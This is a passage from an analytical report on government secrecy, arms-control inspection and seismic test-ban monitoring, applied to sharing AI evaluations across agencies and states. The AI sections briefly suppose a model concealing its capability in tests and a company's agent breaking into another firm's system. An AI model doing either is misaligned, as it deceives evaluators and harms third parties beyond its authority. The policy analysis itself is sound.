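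Appeals are another measure of how often agencies withhold information that would do little harm. Since the 1990s, people whose requests for declassification fail have been able to appeal to a panel drawn from several departments, including Defense and State. The panel has released at least part of most documents it has ruled on. Its members can see the classified material and mostly work for agencies that keep such secrets, so they are unlikely to be careless. But people appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents are decades old, so a reversal may mean that the information is no longer sensitive rather than that the original decision was wrong.

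The official counts measure the volume of classification decisions. In fiscal year 2004, agencies reported 351,150 original decisions, which classify information for the first time, and 15,294,087 derivative ones, which apply existing decisions, according to ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)* (Price, 2015) gave figures of 46,800 and 77,515,636 for fiscal year 2014. Original decisions had fallen by 87% while derivative ones had increased about fivefold, so agencies were making about 1,650 derivative decisions for every original one, up from 44.

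Some of that growth may come from an increase in electronic documents and changes in how agencies counted them. Even so, the ratio shows how far one needlessly cautious decision can spread.

ISOO stopped collecting classification statistics for the 2018 fiscal year, according to a memo listed on the Federation of American Scientists' page *Information Security Oversight Office*. ISOO (2024) says it now gathers only data that are useful for oversight, legally required or helpful to the agencies. That may be sensible, since the old totals showed little about mistakes, but it makes changes over time harder to follow.

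Cost figures are no better as evidence. Moynihan cited an official estimate of $5.2 billion for the direct costs of secrecy in 1996, but that covers justified secrets as well as needless ones. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, found recent figures for spending on clearance investigations confusing because they varied so much.

An agency's security classification guide lists which facts are secret, at what level, why and for how long. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes a review of nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. Eight were deficient in some way, and three failed to give specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. That person is the cautious official of the model, who will probably choose the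 higher marking. Nine guides are too few to represent the whole government, but ISOO's director also told the President that overclassification was a long-standing, systemic problem. An earlier report by the government's declassification advisers, quoted in Aftergood (2013), likewise found the system "compromised by overclassification".

### The 9/11 Commission and the law of 2010

The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that agencies had failed to combine what they knew before the attacks. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, had a visa to enter the United States. It did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI began looking for him only then. The commission blamed several things, including confusion about the legal limits on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. It also described incentives much like those in the model.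 Officials faced criminal, civil and administrative penalties for sharing too much and got little reward for sharing well, while nobody who overclassified information had to suffer the long-term consequences.

The case supports wider sharing among people with clearances more strongly than it supports publication. Security officials also remember that agencies opened up their networks after 2001, and that in 2010 an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, copied some 250,000 diplomatic cables from one of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department responded by cutting that network's access to its cables.

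Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act the same year. The act required regular training for people who classify information and required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices, with reports due in 2013 and 2016. It gave the Department of Homeland Security an officer to help state and local authorities and companies obtain usable information. It also allowed agencies to consider accurate classification when awarding cash bonuses.

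In the model, the bonuses could raise *b* slightly, and the evaluations made it a little more likely that someone would notice needless secrecy. But the act didn't change *H*, because it kept the same standard for classification and added no new penalty for exceeding it. The existing order allows sanctions against people who knowingly classify too much, yet Columbia Journalism Review observed that nobody ever gets fired for it. The magazine reported 92.1 million classification decisions in 2011. The total for 2014 was about 16% lower, but these counts are too rough to show whether the act was responsible.

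### What critics of the bureaucratic account get right

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied to Allison that presidents choose the most important participants in policymaking and set the rules they work under. Presidents appoint the heads of agencies, influence budgets and can move a task from one agency to another. In Krasner's view, agencies make their own policy mainly when the president isn't paying attention. Officials also often take positions that their agency's interests would not predict. During the Cuban missile crisis, the secretary of defense took a more peaceful line than the generals, and in the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967 the defense secretary was again the one arguing for diplomacy.

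Krasner also worried that blaming the bureaucracy excuses elected leaders. That worry applies to AI testing. If the White House tells a civilian centre to stop publishing, as the Wall Street Journal's sources said it did in June 2026, the president's choices may explain the silence better than the NSA's ambitions. Presidents have limited control over agencies, though. Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) reported that many agencies were openly defying President Clinton's new declassification requirements, even as the overall pace of declassification reached a record.

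*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) raises a different objection, that officials who want the same thing may still argue fiercely because they hold different beliefs about what will work. An NSA officer who has seen an adversary change its codes after a leak will rate the chance of harm higher than a Commerce official who has seen only benefits from publication, though both may care equally about national security.

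They also complained that Allison's bureaucratic politics model has so many variables that it can explain almost anything. The bureaucratic account of secrecy could have the same problem, because it can explain withholding a finding as an attempt to protect turf and publishing one as a bid for a bigger budget. The account is useful only if some behaviour would be evidence against it.

### Telling turf from protection

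One way to test why an agency keeps a secret is to check whether the adversary already knows it. Gibbs did this for the Congo crisis of 1960–61, when the United States secretly worked to remove the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and supported Joseph Mobutu, the officer who overthrew him. Soviet newspapers reported at the time that the Americans were paying Mobutu, yet Washington kept the operation secret from its own public. Gibbs concluded that officials were mainly hiding it from Americans. He found little sign of rivalry between agencies, so the case better supports fear of public opposition as the motive. It doesn't rule out that secrecy also protected against Moscow, because an accusation in Pravda was less useful to the Soviets than an American admission would have been.

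The AI equivalent is a finding about an open-weight model, which a foreign government can test for itself. An agency that refuses to release even an overall score would need to explain what the score would reveal that the foreign government couldn't learn from its own tests. It might have a good explanation if the score came from a secret test.

Whom an agency excludes is also evidence of its motive. A protective agency should exclude people according to the risk that they will leak, while an agency guarding its turf should exclude rivals even when they have clearances and need the information. Venona, the American project that decoded Soviet intelligence telegrams from the 1940s, shows how hard the motive can be to judge. The Army didn't tell the CIA about it until 1952, and President Truman may never have been told, although a Soviet spy had revealed the project to Moscow early on. Keeping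 out the CIA looks like rivalry, but the telegrams showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated its wartime predecessor, which could justify excluding the CIA but not the president.

A third test is to offer the agency a safer version of the information. If it objects to publishing a transcript because the transcript reveals a method, it should be willing to release a summary that leaves the method out. The National Nuclear Security Administration did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs instead of weapons data. An agency that rejects every summary, or accepts one only if it can decide who receives it, is probably protecting something besides the method.

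The pattern of an agency's releases can also suggest why it withholds information. Secrecy meant to prevent harm should treat flattering and embarrassing results alike if they are equally sensitive, and it should end when the danger does. If an agency published the tests in which it caught a dangerous model but classified similar tests in which it missed one, that would raise the suspicion that it was protecting its reputation.

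None of these tests rules out the honest disagreement that Bendor and Hammond describe. The two agencies can check for it by showing each other their evidence. If they disagree only about the chance of harm, their estimates should then move closer together. If they agree that the risk is tiny and one still refuses to release the finding, it probably has another reason for withholding it.

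## When will a state give sensitive information to an international body?

A state will give a secret to an international body only if it trusts the body's rules and expects the other members to gain more by keeping to the arrangement than by exploiting what they learn. It has to rely on rules and incentives because no one has the authority to settle a dispute between two governments, as a president can when two agencies disagree about sharing a finding.

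Political scientists have studied this problem mainly for weapons treaties. One theory concerns a state that lets inspectors see its own facilities. Another concerns a state that could share what it has learned about others, often by spying.

### How much can inspectors safely see?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why two rivals rarely agree to the outcome their arms race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, but someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

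A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to expose cheating but secure enough not to invite an attack on the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman model this as a game between a monitoring state and an arming state. In each round, the monitor either offers a division of the disputed prize or starts a conflict, which can range from an arms build-up to a war. The arming state can secretly invest in weapons at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor detects the attempt with probability τ. Both sides discount the next round by a factor δ, so the whole prize is worth 1/(1 − δ).

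Inspections raise τ. They may also raise *M*, which is what the monitor can expect from a conflict that it starts while the inspectors are in place. A deal with inspections is possible if and only if two conditions hold:

Transparency: δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*) − *k*

Security: 1 + δ*M* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *N* is what the arming state can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons, *C* is what it can expect with no deal, and *P* is what it can expect after the monitor catches it. *S* is the surplus, the combined value that both sides lose if the deal collapses. The transparency condition compares what the arming state risks by cheating with what it hopes to gain. The security condition adds what the monitor could get by attacking to what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the total exceeds the value being divided,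 no division will keep both sides in the deal.

These invented numbers satisfy the assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's appendix. δ is 0.9, so the prize is worth 10, and λ and *k* are both 0.1. The arming state can expect 7 from a conflict fought with the new weapons and 3 if there is no deal. Without a deal, it keeps investing, which wastes about 0.53 in total and leaves the monitor with 6.47. The monitor accepts this because it would get only 5 by attacking.

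If satellites and spies alone caught a tenth of failed attempts, the left side of the transparency condition would be 0.09 and the right side 0.26, so the arming state would cheat. To deter cheating, the monitor needs to catch about half of failed attempts.

In the feasible case, inspections raise the detection rate to 60%, and what the inspectors see raises the value of an attack from 5 to 6. The left side of the transparency condition rises to 0.30, which is enough to meet it. The security total is 9.36, below 10. The monitor has no reason to attack, because 6 is less than the 6.47 it could get without a deal.

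In the infeasible case, the inspectors catch cheating just as well, but the sites they visit reveal so much that the monitor would now get 7 from attacking. The security total is 10.26. A deal would have to give the monitor at least 7 to prevent an attack, leaving the arming state at most 3, but the arming state could get about 3.3 by expelling the inspectors and arming. Dropping the inspections does not help, because the chance of detecting cheating falls back to a tenth.

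If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. According to the appendix, a state in this game keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because letting them in would weaken it in a conflict. So its refusal is poor evidence that it has a forbidden weapon.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is on the site. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is fairly easy to check because the plants are few, large and slow. But checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing conventional explosives.

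The same contrast appears in the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see the work. They never limited aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so any limit on aircraft needed inspectors, and Britain refused to accept them. Its ministers feared that inspectors would discover what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop believing in Britain's promise of protection.

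The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows how a better procedure can help states accept inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept the proposal themselves. Later in the decade, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objection, though presented as protective, was mostly a bureaucratic effort to hide waste and incompetence.

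Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. The rivalries they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. They also measure the danger of inspections by what officials believed, and officials who want a treaty may convince themselves that the danger is smaller. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty from changes of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the failed missile talks and the successful ones.

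### When a state knows something about someone else

In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that making them public would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept quiet. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson call this situation a disclosure dilemma. The book extends their article *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), which first tested the idea on nuclear weapons.

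A state faces a dilemma when disclosing information would both help and harm it. The incrimination benefit is what the state gains by proving that a rival broke the rules or that the state itself did not. The adaptation cost is the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour in response to what they learn. For example, after Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces went back and destroyed the graves.

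The previous section treated an agency's refusal to release a summary without the sensitive details as a sign that it was protecting its own authority. Carnegie and Carson give a more innocent reason, which is that the agency may think the summary would be useless. A state that accuses a rival has an obvious interest in being believed, so an accusation without evidence persuades few people. This reason applies less to warnings, since a hospital can patch its software without knowing how anyone found the flaw.

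Instead of publishing sensitive evidence or keeping it secret, a state can give it to an international body in confidence. The body checks the evidence against other sources and publishes only its conclusion. For this to work, the state must trust the body to keep a secret, and everyone else must believe that the body is competent and neutral. Its security doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries with skilled hackers to get into some of his organisation's systems. The members still used the systems because they kept everyone else out.

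Carnegie and Carson's clearest example is the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, whose prosecutors lacked evidence about senior leaders that only intelligence agencies could supply. They write that the tribunal introduced rules to protect confidential evidence, and the United States then passed on intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and others.

Carnegie and Carson also found that almost half of the 106 international organisations they studied had some procedure for handling sensitive information. They then compared several of these organisations before and after their rules changed. When the World Trade Organization strengthened its protection for business secrets, governments submitted more of them, and trade grew in the industries where such secrets matter most.

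In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) study the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The IAEA had mainly checked what members declared about themselves, but in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, it began to accept intelligence from members about each other. Carnegie and Carson report that better protection for intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

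The direction of that result is more certain than its size. The chapter covers the nuclear programmes of 14 countries, nearly all there have been, but Carnegie and Carson follow eight of them only to 1991 or earlier, so the evidence from after the reform comes from the other six (Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria). The Cold War also ended at about the time of the reform. Carnegie and Carson think this made the reform possible, but it could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence even without the reform. The Yugoslav and trade cases reduce this concern because those reforms came at other times and in other fields.

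Confidential sharing also gives power to whoever has the most to share. A body can't demand intelligence that it doesn't know exists, so a state can report its enemies and protect its friends. The United States has given the IAEA more intelligence than any other country has, and *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, says this led to closer scrutiny of Iran than of Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported complaints from Russian diplomats that the agency's inspections had become "intelligence-driven". Such complaints matter even when the intelligence is accurate, because a body that seems to serve one member loses the neutrality that made its conclusions valuable.

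### Iraq: when the inspectors' helpers were spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA deal with Iraq's nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies of its own, so it used an American U-2 spy plane, photographs and tips from several governments, and inspectors on loan from national agencies.

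UNSCOM could hardly have worked without intelligence from states. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme, and outsiders learned its extent only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence creates risks for both agencies and inspectors but is critical to verifying agreements.

In Iraq, information also flowed from the inspections to the United States, which was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time. Coe and Vaynman, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

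The sites that mattered most to the inspectors were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a site like these, and on captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

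This looks very much like the infeasible case above, but that reading assumes the United States would have left Saddam alone once it was sure he had no weapons. In 1998 Congress passed a law that made his removal American policy. If Washington wanted him gone anyway, no inspection could have produced a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in arms control today, both sides must be open to a bargain before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

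The Iraq case also shows a gap in the confidentiality argument. Carnegie and Carson are mainly concerned with protecting the state that supplies intelligence, but UNSCOM failed because it could not protect Iraq from the states helping it. A body that accepts help from intelligence agencies needs rules against giving them its findings in return.

When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC at the end of 1999, it tried to set rules that both Iraq and the governments supplying intelligence would trust. The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade his findings for it. Iraq let UNMOVIC in under threat of war in November 2002, and the inspectors had less than four months before the invasion, which was too little time to tell whether the rules would have persuaded either side.

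### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add some. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received visits to check the declarations, and faced investigations if another member accused them of cheating. The negotiations collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva on 25 July 2001 that the United States would not accept the draft and that further changes could not save it.

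Mahley's three main reasons were that visits could expose American work on defences against germ weapons, could expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and would do little to catch a cheat. These objections are compatible in Coe and Vaynman's terms, because a visit can expose secrets and still fail to detect cheating. A germ weapons programme needs little space and uses the same equipment as a vaccine plant, so a visit has to be very intrusive to find anything, and it may reveal too many secrets long before it reveals enough to detect a violation.

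American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors into their plants, and the Senate approved it in 1997. Biological inspections could expose more sensitive information. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, but a biological weapons programme can begin with a vial, and the strain in it may be a drug company's most valuable possession.

Some of the secrecy may have been meant to spare the government embarrassment. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but some arms control experts thought it came close to breaking the convention. Visits might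 therefore have embarrassed the government as well as exposing its defences to an enemy. Critics also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits before rejecting the draft as too weak.

The draft's confidentiality rules did not change the US position. This fits Carnegie and Carson's theory. The United States would have had to open its own laboratories to visits that it had little hope would incriminate a rival, so even a small risk to its secrets outweighed the benefit. Better safes and stricter penalties for leaks make disclosure less risky, but they don't give a state a reason to disclose.

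### What carries over to AI

Sharing AI evaluations usually requires less of a state than a weapons treaty does, since nobody has to give anything up. A government can send a partner its results without letting the partner check them. The trade-off returns when governments rely on each other's results to decide whether to restrict a model or keep to an agreement, because they then need a way to check that the results were reported honestly.

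The problem of neighbouring secrets also applies directly to AI, because a data centre that trains one model may hold other models, customers' files and military work. States are tempted to report selectively about AI too. The publication of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is consistent with selective reporting, but a single report is weak evidence.

The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is worse for AI models than it was for missiles because models can be copied. A Soviet engineer who saw inside an American missile plant still had to build the missile, but someone who copies a model's weights has the model. Greater access therefore increases the inspector's possible gain very quickly. Copying also makes inspection less conclusive, since finding no violations at one data centre proves little if the host has a second copy elsewhere. The host therefore needs stricter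 limits on inspection while the inspector needs looser ones, which makes agreement harder.

Coe and Vaynman observe that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships, unlike cyber weapons, are large objects that nobody mistakes for civilian ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the idea to technology in general, asking how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. AI is difficult on both counts, since the same model may be used to write business software and to attack a network.

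The machines that train large models are much easier to see. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or undeclared data centres. Some, such as satellite images and records of energy use, need little or no cooperation from the host. Others, such as visits to data centres, need the host's permission, and some need special rules for the chips. The first group can reveal that a large data centre exists, as spies revealed battleships, but not what the model inside it can do.

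*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) argues that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI training and use through six largely independent approaches. Some rely on chips and attached devices, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper adds that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. The hope is to repeat the success of the missile sensor, which revealed the answer to one question and concealed everything else. Cryptographic methods might do this for some facts about a model.

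A model's capability is harder to establish than a missile's type. Two competent laboratories can get different scores from the same model because they gave it different tools or more time. A low score may mean that the testers were unskilled, or that the model or its owner concealed some of its capability. A high score may mean that the test material was in the model's training data. Coe and Vaynman's game allows for missed cheating but not for false alarms. They say that a few false alarms would make little difference, but that more of them would make a deal harder to sustain, because states that keep the rules would be punished anyway. Shared testing standards would therefore help an agreement survive by reducing false alarms, even if they revealed no additional cheating.

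Much of this doesn't apply to open-weight models, because inspectors can examine them without being given access. Companies own most of the evidence about unreleased models, so they also have to agree to share it. A company may fear that its test records would help competitors, and its government may fear they would help foreign spies.

When the European Union accused South Korea in a trade dispute of subsidising its shipbuilders, Korea refused to provide the shipbuilders' costs, saying the figures would help competitors. The EU could not tell whether Korea was protecting a trade secret or hiding a subsidy. An AI company that withholds the transcript of a dangerous test puts foreign governments in the same position. A trusted body could read the transcript in confidence, but the present AI network is a poor candidate because Britain both coordinates it and belongs to it.

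Incident reports will probably be harder to obtain than evaluations of foreign models. A government has a reason to report a rival's accident, but a company would incriminate itself by reporting that its agent broke into another firm's system, and so might a government whose agency was running the agent. On Carnegie and Carson's account, confidentiality alone will bring in few self-incriminating reports. The most likely exceptions are incidents in which the reporting party is the victim, needs help with the repair, or expects the news to come out anyway.

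## How did earthquake monitoring become a shared system despite military secrecy?

Earthquakes and underground nuclear explosions both send waves through the Earth that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. During the Cold War, armed forces used these waves to spy on each other's nuclear tests, and diplomats hoped to use them to police a ban on testing. Governments took about four decades to build a shared network for that purpose, and they kept their own secret networks throughout.

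### The conference of 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had created public pressure for a ban. In September 1957, the United States fired a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. It was the first nuclear explosion to leave all its radioactive products underground, so a country could now test without producing fallout for others to find. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 km) away had detected Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that seismologists protested and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on one recording in Alaska. That recording also showed many other signals of about the same size, so the new figure was doubtful too.

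Experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out whether a control system could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station, while an earthquake should make the ground drop at some of them. The Soviet delegation thought that existing earthquake stations would be enough. Western experts replied that a country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires in its own instruments.

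Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a less sensitive system of 160 to 170 stations on land, and both sides agreed to recommend a version of it. Physics Today reports that the experts called the plan "workable and effective", although they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion.

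The United States already had a secret detection system, run by an Air Force office called AFOAT-1. A 1958 panel report attached to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists its parts as acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic networks and nuclear debris collection. The State Department's published record of a related study still leaves out seven and a half lines on what the system could do.

Intelligence officers also saw something to gain from the Geneva talks. Herbert Scoville of the CIA described the talks in the agency's journal, and the heading of his article, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, calls the experts' conclusions "pregnant with latent purport for intelligence".

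### Wrong numbers that few people could check

In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that new tests in Nevada had led them to raise their estimate of the smallest explosion Penney's system could reliably identify, from five kilotons to about 20. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero.

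Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the network's sensitivity and the strength of the waves from an explosion of a given size. These may have been honest mistakes, since only two of the new explosions had produced good enough data. But earthquake records were mostly on paper and rarely left the institution that owned them, so few outsiders could have corrected him.

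Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country cheating on a test ban could make an explosion's seismic signal up to 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a ban was paying people to find ways round it, though they later admitted that the theory was sound. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, put the reduction at about 70 times for low-frequency waves and 7 to 10 times for high-frequency ones. It concluded that the method wasn't credible above ten kilotons.

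### An open network paid for by the Pentagon

These disputes led the White House to appoint a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. In March 1959 the panel recommended installing modern instruments at 100 to 200 of the world's existing earthquake stations. *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, by Berkner, Benioff and colleagues, called for this to be done within a year, "even if it must be done unilaterally by the U.S." Pure seismology in the United States had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, and the government provided it.

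Most of the money for the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network came through Project Vela, which the Defense Department's research agency began in 1959. But according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a civilian mapping agency, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, installed and managed the network. Foreign universities and observatories therefore received free, carefully calibrated instruments from fellow scientists. *Seismograph diplomacy* reports that the Americans presented the network as an advance in basic seismology and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose to the host countries.

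The first instruments were installed in 1961. At its peak in the early 1970s, the network had about 115 stations across most of the non-communist world, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. The Americans had invited organisations in the Eastern Bloc, but none took part.

Earth scientists used the records to support the theory that the continents move on plates, and to find a better way to recognise explosions. First motions had proved unreliable because background noise often hid them. Seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and reported in 1963 that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions with similar short-period waves. By the late 1960s, this and other advances had given the United States the monitoring ability it had wanted in 1963.

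Open records are useful only if someone looks at them. On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test, and six stations of the new network detected it. Four months later, supporters of a test ban celebrated the detection of another Soviet underground test, which they believed was the first. Few, if any, knew about the October test, and most published lists of tests omitted it until the 1980s.

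### Soviet refusals

Penney's plan required posts on Soviet soil, and the two sides came fairly close on the number. In 1960 the Americans asked for 21 and the Soviets offered 15. They were much further apart on how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event. The Americans wanted 20 visits a year in 1961, while the Soviets, who feared espionage, offered three.

Vela's research helped narrow the gap. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, which left fewer events to inspect. By late 1962 the Americans were asking for only 8 to 10 visits. American and Soviet scientists had also suggested sealed automatic recorders, or "black boxes", that could run without foreign staff. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three, and the talks ended in January 1963.

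The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain that summer banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It created no monitoring body and left each country to rely on satellites, distant seismometers and other systems it could run without entering the other's territory, which diplomats call national technical means. Neither side had to open its territory or reveal its detection systems, but countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

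Bad seismology only partly caused the failure. The Kennedy administration also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. Richards and Zavales argue that governments had asked technical experts how much risk of undetected cheating was acceptable, which was a political question. They estimate that Penney's network, which nobody built, would have detected waves about a tenth the size the Americans had set as their target.

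### Practising for a treaty

In July 1976, before new talks on a full ban on nuclear tests had begun, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international monitoring system. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, says the group worked for 20 years under only two chairmen. By 1978 it had settled on more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data and international centres to process the data. It then tested the design in three large trials.

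In the first, in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries reported to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The stations mostly sent measurements such as a wave's arrival time, which the group called Level I data, and kept the full recordings in their own countries. They sent the data over the world weather service's telecommunications system, according to the Conference on Disarmament's report.

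Full recordings, or Level II data, let other countries redo the analysis instead of trusting the sender's measurements. They also reveal more about how well a station works. The Soviet Union proposed exchanging them in August 1986. A second trial, held in 1991 and reported on by the Conference on Disarmament, used both recordings and measurements. By the third trial, which began in 1995 and involved 60 countries, the main stations were sending recordings continuously to a single centre near Washington.

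The group had no power to start negotiations, and governments could take part without committing to a treaty, which probably made joining easier. When negotiators began work on a ban in 1994, they could start from a system that engineers had already tested.

### How a legal test could look like cheating

While the group was designing its network, the two superpowers were arguing about a more limited treaty. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified the agreement, but both said they were following it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation", mainly because the seismic waves from some Soviet tests looked too large.

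The magnitude of an explosion is a logarithmic measure of the size of its waves, corrected for distance. To estimate the yield, seismologists use the formula

m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. They find the constants a and b from explosions of known yield. For the Nevada test site, a study published in 1981 gave

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

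For the Balapan area of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a study published in 1992 gave

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada constants gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.67, or about 464 kilotons. The Soviet constants give log Y = (6.08 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.17, or about 149 kilotons. Using the Nevada constants therefore makes a legal test look about three times the limit.

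The difference arises because hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of waves travelling down through the Earth, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through. The dispute came to centre on the size of the correction for this effect, known as the bias. At 150 kilotons, the two formulas above differ by 0.40 magnitude units.

An early sign of the problem came in 1960, when the Soviets reported that 660 tons of conventional explosive in Kyrgyzstan had produced waves like those of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter did not believe the report because it gave no details that could confirm it. Richards and Zavales find it consistent with later knowledge, so Soviet secrecy had helped to hide evidence that would eventually have supported the Soviets' own case.

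In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) harshly criticize how American officials responded to evidence of the bias. Evernden, a government geophysicist, had helped to demonstrate it in the early 1970s. By their account, the Defense Department carried out studies showing the bias and cleared them for publication, but the government rejected the conclusions. In 1977 the government accepted a bias of 0.2, although it had evidence for at least 0.40 at Semipalatinsk. With a correction of 0.2, the Nevada formula still puts the test in the example at about 263 kilotons.

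Outsiders could not check the official calculation directly because its constants were classified. They could instead estimate yields from surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock. Sykes and Cifuentes used surface waves to calibrate the other waves and found a large bias (*Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, 1984). Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods on 33 Soviet tests from that research and found that the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did.

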